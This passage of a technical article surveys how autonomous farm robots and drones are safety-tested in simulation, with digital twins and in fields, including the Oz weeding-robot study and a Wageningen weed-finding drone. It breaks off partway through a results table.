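# Safety testing of autonomous farm and outdoor robots in simulation, with digital twins and at physical test sites

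## What has to be shown before a robot works alone in a field

Before releasing a farm or outdoor robot that moves without a driver, developers test whether it will injure people or animals or damage property. These robots include field robots (ground machines that weed, mow or haul with nobody on board), driverless tractors, and crop-spraying drones. The tests take place in simulation, on test tracks and in real fields. No test fully reproduces a working field, so it is uncertain how far any result applies elsewhere.

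### The machines and the harm they do

KAN's *Driverless* (2025) broadly divides ground machines into towing machines that replace the conventional tractor and specialised robots that hoe, weed or spray single plants. (KAN is the German commission in which employers, employees, the state and the accident insurers agree positions on safety standards.) Existing tractors can also be made driverless. *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless* (Mark, 2026) describes a kit from the manufacturer Agco that uses a map supplied by the farmer to plan and carry out a simple field task with little further input. Orchard carriers haul fruit or tools between rows of trees, and robotic mowers cut grass with moving blades. FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (2026) reports that high prices, poor rural connectivity and farmers' scepticism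 could still slow the spread of driverless tractors. Poor connectivity also affects safety, because anyone supervising a tractor from a distance depends on the link.

The most obvious danger is that the machine hits someone. The orchard carrier in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) weighs 1.9 tonnes loaded and travels at up to 3 metres per second, enough to crush a person. It also carries picking and pollinating tools with moving parts. Some tools can injure people without touching them. The robot in *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025), for example, has UV-C lamps that can harm anyone who comes too close.

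Machines also leave their assigned area. MLIT's *農薬散布における無人航空機の事故の状況*, a leaflet from Japan's transport ministry, describes a drone that flew past the end of its spray line and hit a utility pole. Vehicles roll over on slopes. Washington State L&I's *Experienced Operator Crushed in Tractor Rollover* (2025) describes a fatal accident in a cherry orchard, where an ordinary driven tractor slid in soft soil while turning near a 12-foot (3.7-metre) embankment and trapped a man with more than 20 years' experience. A robot working there would face the same soil conditions. Drones can fall. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident DJI, Tuesday 18 November 2025* (2025) records one that fell in New South Wales after striking a power line.

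Pesticide spraying accounted for about 80% of Japan's drone accidents in fiscal 2023, by the ministry's count. The share was about 70% in fiscal 2024, and wires were a frequent cause, according to Handa City's *無人航空機による農薬等の空中散布を行う皆さんへ*. Neither figure comes with a count of flights, so they can't be used to calculate the risk per flight.

The record for driverless ground machines is even thinner. Shutske points out in *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines* that safety engineers usually estimate the probability of an accident from past injuries, and that these data do not exist for new machines. KAN reports that climbing on and off accounts for at least half of the accidents on manually operated farm machinery, so robots may well prevent injuries to operators, but that would not protect someone walking at the edge of the field.

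### Why a field is hard to test in

Much of the method for testing automated vehicles comes from the car industry, and some of it does not suit farm machines. In *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), Felske, Redenius and colleagues at the machinery maker Claas and two German universities point out that farm machines have unusual shapes (a trailed sprayer may be more than 48 metres wide) and change the ground as they work. For example, a mower's first pass over a meadow changes the conditions for its second.

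The crop also changes as it grows. A robot that works well among seedlings in May faces taller plants in June, and a developer who wants to test in May conditions again may have to wait a year. MathWorks' *Why Digital Twins Are the Key to Safer, Smarter Offroad Machines* lists seasonal test windows, dust, mud and glare among the reasons for testing virtually. Seasonal limits on testing are a real difficulty, though MathWorks sells simulation software and has a commercial interest in recommending it.

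Felske and colleagues count low speed as a help, since farm machines typically work at 20 km/h or less and can stop in a short distance. How short depends on the ground. Leaving out reaction time, a vehicle that brakes at the limit of its grip needs a distance of

d = v² / (2g(μ cos θ − sin θ)),

where v is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity, μ the friction coefficient between wheel and soil, and θ the angle of the descent. At 20 km/h on level ground with μ = 0.6, the distance is 2.6 metres. Put the same machine on a 10-degree descent and let wet soil halve the friction, and it needs 12.9 metres. A stopping test on the dry, level field would miss most of that.

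Sensing is also harder in a field than in a laboratory, where the light is steady and the engineers know every obstacle. Science Norway's *How agricultural robots can revolutionise sustainable farming*, an opinion piece about work at the Norwegian university NMBU, describes shifting shadows, rising dust, plants that lean into the path and firm soil that turns to mud or ruts. People are harder to detect than on a road because they kneel to work or lie down in the crop. KAN's *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025) therefore calls for test dummies that represent adults and children in everyday clothes, standing, kneeling and lying. KAN stresses that the danger zones are generally open to the public and considers current assistance systems inadequate for detecting people there.

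The kiwifruit project's engineers reviewed the standards for automated guided vehicles, which carry loads around industrial sites, and found the vehicles' safety systems insufficient for an environment as variable as an orchard. They used a general machine-safety standard, ISO 13849-1, instead, because ISO 18497, the standard for automated farm machines, was still in preparation.

### Five terms and one weeding robot

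Suppose a company builds a small battery-powered robot that hoes between rows of carrots at walking pace, with a camera and a laser scanner in front and a steel hoe behind.

The company first writes down the robot's **operating domain**, the conditions in which it may work, such as carrots up to a certain height, slopes up to 5 degrees, daylight, and adult workers nearby. This description will always omit something, so Felske and colleagues adopt a car-industry convention for handling omissions. If the list has no entry for frost, the robot stays in its shed on a frosty morning under a restrictive reading and goes out under a permissive one. The restrictive reading is the safer default for a machine that works alone, but it means losing working days. Felske and colleagues also add a category for the farm work itself, with entries that change value when an event triggers them. For example,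 hoeing turns crusted soil into loose soil, and the robot has to be able to brake on both.

Detecting a person and stopping is a **safety function**, meaning that its failure directly raises the risk of harm. On a tractor, it has to cover the implement as well. KAN wants the tractor's safety system to recognise the attached implement and prevent the tractor from moving off if the combination is unsafe.

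**Verification** checks whether the robot meets its written requirements, such as stopping within one metre once it detects an upright adult. **Validation** checks whether a robot that meets those requirements is safe in real use. The carrot robot could pass every verification test and still be unfit for release because nobody wrote a requirement about kneeling workers.

The Japan Transport Safety Board's *航空事故調査報告書* (2025) includes the flight log from a drone accident in Fukushima in June 2024. The pilot landed a 28.5-kilogram spraying drone to change its battery but left it in its automatic line-spraying mode. The motors would stop only after several landing conditions, including near-minimal motor output, had held for a full second. The pilot let the control stick return to centre after about 0.8 seconds, and the motors sped up again. The pilot then pulled the stick back down but also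 moved it 8.6% to the left. In that mode, any sideways movement beyond about 5% commanded a four-metre shift to the next spray line, even when the drone was on the ground. The drone tipped over, slid, and struck an assistant about nine metres from the landing spot. Its propellers badly injured the assistant's hands.

The Board attributed the sideways movement to the missed mode switch and the faulty landing technique, and named the design as a possible contributor. The assistant was also standing much closer than the 20 metres prescribed in the manual. But the line-change function had worked as its designers intended, so it would have passed a test against that intention. The manufacturer later changed the specification so that the shift now needs about 90% of full stick movement.

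The last term, **test oracle**, means the rule, often automated, for deciding whether a test had the expected result. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, divides a test case into the state beforehand, the input, the expected outcome and the state afterwards. In a test of the carrot robot, the robot stands at the start of a row, a dummy enters from the left, and the robot should stop and end up standing still with the hoe raised. If the oracle uses the distance between the dummy and the centre of the robot, a run in which the hoe swings over the dummy's legs counts as a pass. *Physical AI* (2026) classes such errors as an "objective gap" and recommends checking the automatic verdicts against physical outcomes.

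### From simulation to paid work

Car makers who follow the German PEGASUS method run their scenarios in simulation first, then on proving grounds, then in traffic. The NMBU group goes from simulation to the laboratory to controlled field conditions. For the carrot robot, a finer division looks like this:

| Setting | What is real | What is modelled | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | At most the control method | Robot, sensors, field, people | Building the models; after that, little per run |
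| Software-in-the-loop | The robot's own software | Sensors, motors, field, people | The same, plus connecting the software to the simulator |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software and some parts, such as the onboard computer or motor controller | The rest of the robot, the field, people | A test bench and spare parts; runs take real time |
| Test track | The whole robot, the ground, the day's weather | People (as dummies), usually the crop | A site, staff and a prototype that may break |
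| Trial field | The whole robot, soil and crop | People (as dummies, or staff following a script) | Land, staff and part of a growing season; few repeats |
| Supervised commercial work | Everything, including passers-by | Nothing | A supervisor's wages and some risk to real people |

Even the bottom row differs from the final use, because the supervisor is a protection that the robot will later lack.

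Software-in-the-loop tests can expose mistakes that an idealised model misses, such as a braking command that waits behind less urgent messages. A hardware bench uses real components, so it also captures behaviour that nobody outside the supplier can model well. For example, motor controllers often contain filters and protective limits that the vendor gives no access to.

Chur and colleagues write that real-world tests are the most realistic but cost more, take longer and are harder to reproduce. Among the papers that their review sorted under test environments, 43 deal with simulation and only 13 with real-world testing.

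### Where simulation and field part

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a machine behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the same task in the field. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate this difference in performance from the difference between the simulated and real worlds that causes it. They define the performance gap as

G = |J_sim − J_real|,

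where J is the expected score of one and the same controller in each world. An average is a blunt instrument for safety. Imagine that the carrot robot stops for 98 people out of 100 in simulation and for 98 out of 100 in the field. G is zero. Yet the two simulated misses may have happened in fog and the two real ones with people lying between the rows, in which case the simulation has pointed the engineers at the wrong problem.

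Physics is one source of the gap between simulation and reality. Simulators typically reduce contact between bodies to a few points with simplified friction, and they ignore random variation in the ground or treat it as uniform noise. Few model the battery, although a drop in its voltage reduces the torque the motors can deliver. Simulators usually leave out wear and temperature too.

Simulators also reproduce sensors imperfectly. Simple camera models omit lens flare and the distortion that comes from reading an image line by line. The carrot robot's simulated field may not include the low sun that blinds its camera. Laser-scanner models poorly reproduce how different materials reflect a beam at different angles. Real sensor noise varies with light, temperature and movement, while many simulators add random scatter of a fixed size.

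Simulated surroundings tend to be too tidy, with clean layouts and coarse shapes instead of irregular terrain. There may also be too few of them, which better graphics cannot fix. *Physical AI* describes this as a distribution gap, which arises when the simulated starting positions, objects and tasks do not cover those the robot later encounters.

People are the hardest part of a simulation to model. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated humans usually follow predefined motion patterns with basic reactions to the robot, but that real behaviour depends on context and is often irrational. A simulated worker who always steps aside will make almost any robot look safe. Simulated dogs and deer also need scripts, and whoever writes them has to guess how the animals will behave.

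Finally, the simulator itself has faults. It advances time in steps, and small errors add up over a long run. It checks for collisions only at intervals, using simplified shapes. At one metre per second and 20 checks per second, the carrot robot travels five centimetres between checks. Controllers that learn in simulation can score well by exploiting such flaws, which don't exist outdoors. Simulations also tend to lack the protections of real robots, such as virtual walls or a gradual stop when the radio link fails. This omission is serious in a safety test because the missing protection may be the function being tested.

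To isolate the physics, engineers can send the same sequence of commands to the simulated and the real machine and compare the responses, as *Physical AI* recommends. Without this check, they may struggle to find the cause of a mismatch, because feedback enlarges any error. A slightly late stop, for example, changes the next camera image, which changes the next command. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that a perfect copy of the world is not achievable, and is not necessary if the controller tolerates the differences. Engineers therefore have to judge fidelity one aspect at a time. For example, a simulation used to test braking needs accurate wheel slip, but its colors don't have to be exact.

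### Simulators and digital twins

In the strict sense, a digital twin is a model of one particular machine or site that has been checked against measurements from it, and live data often keeps the model up to date. MathWorks uses the term more broadly for virtual test benches in general, which are simulators on which engineers vary the dust, light and terrain around a machine. A general simulator of the carrot robot might assume new tyres and typical loam, while a twin of robot number 12 would include the grip of its worn tyres, as measured last week, on the clay of the farm where it works.

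The stricter kind of digital twin supports narrower and stronger claims. It can track wear and temperature, which ordinary simulators leave out, but only while measurements keep coming. A twin based on a May survey of the carrot field is a poor guide to that field in June, and a twin of robot 12 gives no assurance about robot 13 until someone measures robot 13 too.

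## The Oz weeding robot, tested in virtual fields and in real ones

Oz is a robot that weeds vegetable crops. Its maker, Naïo Technologies of Toulouse, tests new software in real fields. *The virtual lands of Oz* (Robert, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers at LAAS-CNRS, a laboratory in the same city, tested one version in simulation while the company tested it in the field. The researchers did not see the field results until they had finished analysing their own, and the two groups then compared the faults they had found. Nobody knew the software's faults when the tests were designed, so the researchers could not design the virtual fields to expose those particular faults.

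### The robot and its simulator

Oz is 75 centimetres long, weighs 120 kilograms with its tools and travels between the crop rows at 0.4 metres per second. A laser scanner at the front follows the line of vegetables. Red stakes stand about 50 centimetres beyond the last plant at each end of a row, and the robot uses its cameras to find them and make a U-turn into the next row. Contact sensors trigger an emergency stop if the robot bumps into something. Robert and colleagues consider this enough to prevent injuries, given the robot's low speed, its moderate weight and tools that are not dangerous by themselves. They worry more about a badly controlled path, which could damage the crop or take the robot out of the field and onto a road.

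Naïo had built a software-in-the-loop simulator on Gazebo, a general-purpose program that many robotics researchers use. Oz's real software, about 151,000 lines of code, received simulated sensor data and sent back wheel speeds. The engineers first modelled the contact between wheels and ground accurately to reproduce mud, stones and sliding. But a workstation with two quad-core processors and 64 gigabytes of memory could not run this model even for a flat field of three short rows. The engineers therefore replaced the wheels with plain cylinders and left out ground friction. They did not model the effect of the weeding tools.

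After this disappointment, Naïo used the simulator only as a quick check before going outdoors, usually with a single run in the same three-row field. The engineers thought simulation was too far from reality to be worth more effort.

### Generating the fields and judging the runs

The researchers wanted many different fields, so they first worked with Naïo's engineers over several meetings to describe how fields can vary. The resulting world model covers the crop (cabbages or leeks), the stakes, the weeds, the unevenness of the ground and the mission that the farmer enters. It began with more than 30 parameters, which the researchers cut to 15 because the engineers asked for simplifications. For example, they removed the possibility of a missing or misplaced stake, which the engineers judged too hard for the robot.

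A program then generated each test in two steps. First, it drew a random value for every parameter. To keep the values consistent, it required N − 1 row spacings for a field with N rows, and rows of nearly the same length. Second, it built a virtual field from these values. It used a noise function to compute a relief map from a single roughness value, and it used the planting density to compute coordinates for every cabbage, with some random misalignment and some plants missing. The same 15 values can therefore produce many different fields.

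The model contains no people, animals or vehicles, though the researchers planned to add moving obstacles later. The results below concern navigation and cannot show whether Oz stops for a person.

Judging the runs was harder than generating them. Naïo's testers normally watched the robot and decided by eye, which is impractical for hundreds of runs, and the company had no written list of requirements that a program could check. The researchers therefore worked with Naïo's experts to draw up eight checks as a test oracle, the means of deciding whether a run passed. They organised the discussion around five kinds of misbehaviour that they knew from an earlier robot: errors in the phases of a mission, abnormal movement, critical events such as collisions, mishandled error reports and faulty perception.

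| Check | Part of the verdict? | Runs that violated it, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| A U-turn takes 5 to 7 manoeuvres | Yes | 0 |
| The robot keeps a reference distance from the vegetables | No | Not counted |
| It weeds the rows in the right order | Yes | 70 |
| It stays below its maximum speed | No | Not counted |
| It hits no vegetables or stakes | Yes | 142 |
| It stays inside the field | Yes | 57 |
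| It knows its own position to a set precision | No | Not counted |
| It stops within a set distance after reporting an error | Yes | 14 |

Only five checks decided whether a run passed. Naïo treated distance from the vegetables as a performance issue as long as the robot did not hit them. It did not strictly require exact self-localisation, since Oz steers by the rows and stakes. The researchers switched off the speed check after trial runs because of a problem caused by the simulator.

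A robot that aborted its mission could still pass if it reported an error and stopped promptly. That is sensible for a safety test, but a farmer would want a separate count of how often the robot aborts its missions.

All the checks treated the robot as a point at its centre, the same shortcut that would let the carrot robot's hoe swing over a dummy's legs. In some runs, the oracle measured the robot as only one or two centimetres past the field boundary, which lay 1.5 metres beyond the stakes and outer rows. Because the oracle measured from the robot's centre, the body had gone tens of centimetres too far.

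### What 400 runs showed

The researchers generated 80 fields and ran the mission five times in each. A run took about three and a half minutes, so the campaign took about 24 hours. Of the 400 runs, 192 failed. Collisions with plants or stakes were the most common violation, and many runs failed more than one check. In one of them, Oz left the permitted area during a U-turn, then hit a stake and three leeks.

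This software had passed Naïo's quick check and gone on to field testing. The simulator could have exposed its problems from the start, but a single easy field did not trigger them.

The 48% failure rate does not show how often Oz would fail on a farm, because the program drew its fields from the permitted ranges without regard to how common each kind of field is, and its simulated ground was rougher than the real ground on which Naïo tested. The published field results include the number of failures but not the number of missions, so there is no outdoor failure rate for comparison.

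The repeated runs are arguably the most useful part of the study for anyone interpreting a safety test. In 23 of the 80 fields, the same robot passed some runs and failed others, even though its software and mission were unchanged.

| Failures in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fields | 32 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 25 |
| Passing runs from these fields | 160 | 20 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 0 |

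Oz passed 208 runs, but 48 of them (23%) were in fields where it failed at least once. An engineer who ran each field only once would have seen failures in about 38 fields on average, whereas five runs per field revealed failures in 48. In 12 fields, Oz passed once and failed the other four times.

Suppose that the robot fails in a certain field with probability p on each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing k passes in a row is then

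P(k passes) = (1 − p)ᵏ.

With a failure probability of p = 0.2 per run, a single run passes 80% of the time, and all five runs pass 33% of the time. An engineer needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of catching such a fault. For the 32 fields that never produced a failure, five clean runs in each rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure probabilities above about 45%, so they don't show that the robot is safe in those fields.

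Robert and colleagues attribute such variation to decision methods that involve chance, or to the timing of programs that run in parallel, as they often do in robots. The real Oz runs the same software, so a single successful physical demonstration deserves the same caution, and nobody can repeat it outdoors with exactly the same soil and light. Some of the variation may also have come from the simulator, because one of its faults (described below) appeared only in some runs.

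### The comparison with the field sessions

Naïo shared its reports from five field sessions. Each session took half a day, but loading, travelling and setting up left one or two hours for testing. The testers recorded 23 navigation failures. The researchers and engineers went through the faults together about four months after the last session, when the company understood most of the causes.

Both the field tests and the simulations found the main fault: Oz handled its U-turns badly and came out of them at the wrong angle or in the wrong row. This fault explains 15 of the 23 field failures, and about 75% of the failing virtual runs included a violation connected with a U-turn. The symptoms looked different because a tester outdoors stopped the robot before it hit anything, while in simulation it drove on into the leeks. Naïo tried several patches but never located a specific error, and eventually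 rewrote the whole U-turn function.

Tests in both the virtual and real fields also showed that when Oz loses track of the row, it continues in a direction inferred from its recent path, which sometimes leads into the crop. In the real fields, one cause was a long gap where many plants in succession had failed to grow. The virtual fields had unrealistically short gaps of two or three plants, which caused no trouble, but their ground was also unrealistically rough and tilted the laser scanner up and down until it lost the row. A simulation with the same short gaps and realistic ground might have missed the fault. When the study appeared, Naïo was still looking for a better method and advised farmers to fill long gaps with stakes or other objects.

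Only the simulation revealed that Oz needs more room to turn than Naïo had allowed. Outdoors, the testers did not measure how far the robot swung out, so the problem may have occurred there unnoticed. Naïo confirmed the problem but did not change the software, because shorter manoeuvres would have made the U-turn even harder. Instead, it revised the conditions of use to provide more space at the row ends. This narrowed the operating domain, and the safety of the turn now depends partly on farmers leaving that space.

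Two faults appeared only in the field. In the first, the image-processing software sometimes detected a single red stake as two, and the robot stopped with an error because the stakes seemed wrongly spaced. The oracle did not check whether error reports were justified, so the researchers inspected every virtual run that ended with this error and found that the robot really was in the wrong row each time. The simulated stakes stood out too clearly against the plain ground and sky to be detected twice. In the second fault, which the testers saw only once, the wheels skidded, the robot misjudged how far it had travelled and it finished its mission more than 1.5 metres beyond the stakes. A fault like this could put a robot on a road, and a simulator without ground friction could hardly have reproduced it.

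The row-alignment fault falls between these groups. At the start of a row, Oz sometimes took a wide detour and left the first stretch unweeded. The same behaviour occurred in the virtual runs, but the check on distance from the vegetables did not count towards the verdict. Once the researchers knew about the field failure, they rewrote that check to look for large distances and rapid changes. The new check detected the detour and variants that nobody had seen outdoors, including one in which the robot weeded the wrong side for three metres. Because the simulator logs raw positions and the researchers analyse them separately, they can apply a new check to old runs without repeating them. Naïo considered the fault minor, since real rows are usually more than 100 metres long, and did not look for a fix.

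In two virtual runs, Oz kept driving past the end of a row as if the row continued. This did not happen in any of the five field sessions. Naïo later saw rare cases of it on real robots but had not found the cause, so it is unclear whether the virtual and real failures are the same.

The simulator also produced two kinds of false alarm. In 14 runs, the robot stopped too late after reporting an error. The cause was a fault in the simulation scripts, not the timing fault in Oz's software that the researchers had suspected. The simulated robot also went too fast down slopes, because the simplified physics ignored the braking effect of the motors. The speed check was therefore switched off, which removed these false alarms but also meant that the tests could no longer detect a robot that really was going too fast.

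Robert and colleagues conclude that the virtual tests revealed most of the software issues found in the field, but whether that is right depends on how the issues are counted. The field sessions exposed five distinct faults, and the blind simulation found two of them. It found a third, enough for a bare majority, only with a check that the researchers rewrote after hearing about the field results. Simulation does much better if each fault is weighted by how often it occurred, because the two faults found blind account for 19 of the 23 field failures. The count of failures matters more to a company that wants to save on field trips, while the count of distinct faults matters more to someone deciding whether the robot is safe to release, because a single skid out of the field can cause an accident.

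The matching is also somewhat uncertain because the two sides did not review all 192 failing runs together, and some failures may have other causes, including more simulator errors. Naïo patched the software between sessions, so the testers and the researchers did not always have the same version.

Maintaining the simulator was a burden for a small company, and an update to Gazebo broke it. Naïo eventually replaced the Gazebo version with a much lighter simulator of its own. It had first tried to make the simulation as realistic as its computers allowed, but it came to prefer variety and now runs a set of different virtual fields instead of one.

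### Old bugs from Mana and ArduPilot

Two earlier studies started with bugs that developers had already fixed and examined whether a simulator could have reproduced them.

The first concerned Mana, an experimental robot for rough terrain. In 2017, several of the Oz researchers examined 33 bugs in its navigation software. According to Robert and colleagues, only one of the 33 needed a high-fidelity simulation. That bug involved mechanical vibration, which the simulator did not include. Mana could also take completely different routes when exactly the same test was repeated.

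In a second, larger study, *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (2018), Timperley, Afzal and colleagues examined bugs in ArduPilot, open-source software that steers drones, model aircraft and ground vehicles. They searched more than 29,000 recorded code changes for bug fixes and filtered the results by keyword. Two people checked what remained, and a third settled disagreements, which left 228 bugs. For each bug, they worked out what it takes to trigger it, mostly by reading the code and its description and sometimes by running the faulty version.

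The researchers had expected most of the bugs to be impractical to reproduce in simulation, but only 10 of the 228 required particular physical hardware, and 4 of those affected only lights and sounds. Another 13 needed several events to happen at once, and 22 depended on surroundings such as wind or on a person launching the aircraft by hand. Far more, 81, appeared only under certain software configurations.

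One of these bugs arose because a programmer left out a single statement, so an order to release the parachute also started a motor test. If the drone was on the ground with its motors disarmed, the order armed them without the user's permission. Timperley and colleagues exposed the bug in simulation with only two commands, one to disarm the drone and one to release the parachute. The bug doesn't depend on wind or terrain, but to find it a tester has to enable the parachute in the settings and think of sending the release command to a drone on the ground.

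The main weakness of such studies as evidence for testing in simulation is that they show a simulator can reproduce a bug once someone knows what to look for, but not that a test team would have found it. For example, Naïo's simulator could reproduce the U-turn fault from the beginning, but its engineers still took the faulty software into the field. The Oz study is stronger on this point because its researchers did not know the faults in advance.

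A collection of fixed bugs is also a biased sample. Timperley and colleagues acknowledge that simple bugs may dominate because they are easier to report and fix. A fault that appears once a season, on wet clay in low sun, may never be included. Timperley and colleagues often could not tell whether a bug had first appeared in the field or in simulation, and they caution that ArduPilot has a relatively simple control design. A robot that steers by plants probably depends more on its surroundings than a drone that follows commands and preset routes. The Oz results are consistent with this, since two of the five faults from the field involved camera images and wheel grip.

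In all three projects, simulations cruder than the engineers wanted could still reproduce many real faults. These results are evidence against the belief at Naïo that a test is worthwhile only under realistic conditions. Running many varied simulations is therefore useful even before the simulated physics is accurate, though it cannot replace tests of skidding or of vision in poor light.

### Newer farm simulators

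Recent simulators can run larger and more detailed fields than the Oz researchers' simulator, which had trouble simulating three short rows. *AgriGen* (Bajpai, Tleiji and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator of row crops, orchards and vineyards with realistic images and 65 plant models. It loads only the parts of a field close to the robot, so the size of the field hardly affects the speed. On one desktop computer, it ran at about 40 frames per second both for a plot 50 metres across and for terrain 50 kilometres across.

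AgriGen can also randomly vary the light, the shape of the ground and the friction. The friction and the realistic images matter most here, because the Oz simulation had neither and missed one fault involving skidding and another involving camera images. But random friction helps only if the range includes the values a robot meets on real soil, and Bajpai and colleagues report no friction measurements from real soil. Their only performance figures are frame rates, and they don't compare the simulator with a physical robot or a real field, so the only evidence of its realism so far is how it looks.

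*Agri-Sim* (Shi, Xue and colleagues, 2026) simulates a tomato greenhouse and a two-armed harvesting robot on a mobile base. The robot drove to a given point without a collision in 45 of 50 attempts (90%). In another 50 trials, it had to pick a tomato, pass it from one arm to the other and put it in a box. The planning software found usable arm movements in 48 trials (96%), and the robot completed the whole task in 43 (86%). An evaluation that stopped at planning would have missed two failed grasps, two failed handovers and one failed placement.

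The harvesting test left out most of what makes picking difficult. The simulator supplied the tomato's exact position, so the robot did not have to find it. The fruit attached to the gripper automatically, and the simulator did not model gripping force, damage or the stem breaking. All 50 driving trials used the same greenhouse layout and obstacles, so they are a much narrower sample than 80 random fields.

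The worst gap for safety is that Shi and colleagues did not keep records of individual trials. A driving trial counted as failed if the robot hit something or did not reach its goal within two minutes, and they cannot say how many of the five failures were of each kind. The 90% figure therefore does not separate collisions, which may be dangerous, from failures to reach the goal in time, which are a nuisance. The Oz researchers could run a new check on their logs, but nobody can do that for these trials. Shi and colleagues also tested no physical robot and leave the comparison with reality to future work.

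CropCraft has come closest to a field check. *CropCraft* (Bertoglio, Pierre and colleagues, 2025) presents it as an open-source generator for several kinds of crop, including mixed planting and vineyards. It can curve the rows, scatter stones, vary the size of the plants and place weeds in patches, as they grow in real fields. Since the program sets the position of every plant, it can label each laser reflection and each pixel correctly. These labels provide much of the information needed for a perception oracle, a kind of check that the Oz team had judged too laborious to build.

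It also has limitations. Plants do not bend when a robot or the wind pushes them. A user can set the probability that a plant is missing, but if each plant has an independent 10% chance of being missing, ten in a row will almost never be missing. The user would have to deliberately add a long gap of the kind that confused Oz.

Bertoglio and colleagues tested the images without driving a robot. They trained a program on 1,050 synthetic pictures to separate maize, weeds and bare ground, then gave it real photographs. They scored each class by overlap. For weeds, this is the area correctly labelled as weed divided by the total area that either is weed or was labelled as weed. Averaged over the three classes, the score was 96.1% on synthetic pictures and 70.0% and 73.9% on two sets of real ones.

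They put the sim-to-real gap at about 10 percentage points, but that figure compares their program with others trained on real photographs from the same sets. By the definition in the previous section, which compares the same system in simulation and in reality, the gap is 26 points on one set and 22 on the other. An engineer who relied on the simulation score would be far too optimistic, especially about weeds, for which the score fell from 91.9% in simulation to 38.5% and 49.4% on the real sets. Part of the drop is probably due to differences between the weed species in the synthetic and real pictures.

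In *Towards Over-Canopy Autonomous Navigation*, Liu, Yandun and Kantor (2024) used CropCraft to build virtual test fields, then tested the same navigation system on a physical robot outdoors. The robot straddles crop rows and follows them with a laser scanner. In young maize, its average distance from the centre line was 0.97 centimetres in simulation and 4.76 centimetres in a real field. In taller maize, the figures were 2.45 and 5.58 centimetres. The error was larger in taller maize both in simulation and in the field, but the real error was about five times the simulated one in young maize and about twice the simulated one in taller maize.

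The real errors were still well within the 22.5 centimetres that the robot could stray before damaging plants, so the simulation led to the right practical conclusion on those rows. The real test stretches were only 48 and 47 metres long, compared with 200 metres in simulation. Liu and colleagues tested curved rows only in simulation, where the average error rose to 9.21 centimetres. If the error were two and a half times as large in a real field, it would exceed the 22.5-centimetre limit and the robot would damage the crop.

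They also measured how accurately the system located the rows while a person drove the robot. In taller maize, the average position error was almost the same in simulation (3.74 centimetres) and in the field (3.75 centimetres). Yet the robot's steering error was more than twice as large in the field. Errors in locating the rows therefore do not seem to explain the whole difference, and the ground, the wheels or the estimate of the robot's own movement may have contributed. Finding out which did would require replacing simulated parts with real ones step by step, as researchers did with a weed-finding drone.

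## A weed-finding drone measured at six levels of realism

Rick van Essen, Eldert van Henten and Gert Kootstra of Wageningen University in the Netherlands started with a fully simulated drone and replaced its simulated parts with real ones step by step, until a real drone was searching a real field for weeds. They did this to trace any loss of performance to its cause.

### Learning to search on a grid

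Drones usually survey a field row by row, which wastes battery power if the weeds grow in patches. In *UAV-based path planning for efficient localization of non-uniformly distributed weeds*, van Essen, van Henten and Kootstra (2025) trained a planner to send the drone to the patches instead. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, gets a numerical reward for each, and gradually learns to choose actions that bring higher rewards.

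The simulated field was a grid of 48 by 48 cells with about 100 weeds, typically in a few clusters. The drone could see the 11 by 11 block of cells around it. It could move one cell north, south, east or west and, in later experiments, land. It earned 1 point for each weed it found. It lost 0.5 points for each move, 1 for trying to leave the field and 150 for running out of battery, which counted as a crash.

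A neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect from action a in situation s, and the drone takes the action with the highest estimate. Training pushes each estimate towards

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just earned, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the possible next actions a′, and γ = 0.95 makes later rewards count for less. Training took ten million moves. At one move per second, a real drone would have needed almost four months of non-stop flying.

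The simulator had no images, wind or propellers. On a real drone, separate software finds the weeds in each photograph, and a flight controller turns "fly north" into motor commands, so the simulator only had to imitate the results of these two parts. This avoided most of the trouble Naïo had with graphics and physics. Aljalbout and colleagues list this kind of simplified input among the ways to narrow the gap between simulation and reality.

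The planner also gets a rough prior map of where the weeds are, which can come from a quick high-altitude flight or an earlier survey. Each move subtracts half as much reward as finding a weed adds, so crossing bare ground is worthwhile only if the map indicates enough weeds on the far side.

### Domain randomisation and the prior map

The simulator created a new field for every run. This is domain randomisation, which means training a controller under widely varying simulated conditions in the hope that real conditions fall within the range covered. Engineers can vary light, textures, friction, mass, sensor noise and delays. Aljalbout and colleagues write that drone navigation was one of the earliest applications and that the method reduces the need for painstaking calibration. Some later versions widen the ranges automatically as the controller improves, while others set them using real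 recordings.

The Wageningen simulator varied the number and positions of the weeds. It also added errors to the drone's detections and to the prior map by removing some weeds, inventing others and shifting the rest slightly. To find out how good the map had to be, the researchers compared five levels of quality:

| Prior map | Weeds missing from the map | Map resolution (cells) | Weeds found after 300 moves |
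|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | None | 49% |
| Low quality | 40% | 2 × 2 | 80% |
| Moderate | 20% | 12 × 12 | 97% |
| High | 5% | 24 × 24 | 98% |
| Perfect | 0% | 48 × 48 | 99% |

Van Essen and colleagues' conclusion that map quality had only a minor effect holds from the moderate level upwards. Without a map, the planner found only half of the weeds, while a row-by-row flight found all of them in 276 moves. They also trained a separate planner for each level, so no planner trained with a decent map was tested with a useless one.

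### Replacing the simulated parts

In a follow-up study, the same researchers tested a planner of this kind at six levels of realism. They measured recall, the share of weeds that the drone found. For levels 2 to 5 they used an orthomosaic, an image of the whole field stitched together from aerial photographs. At levels 4 and 5, the simulated drone flew by moving a window across this image.

| Level | Weed positions | Prior map | Weed detection | Flight | Mean recall | Trial 1 | Trial 2 |
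|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | 0.85 | – | – |
| 2 | Real | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | 0.81 | – | – |
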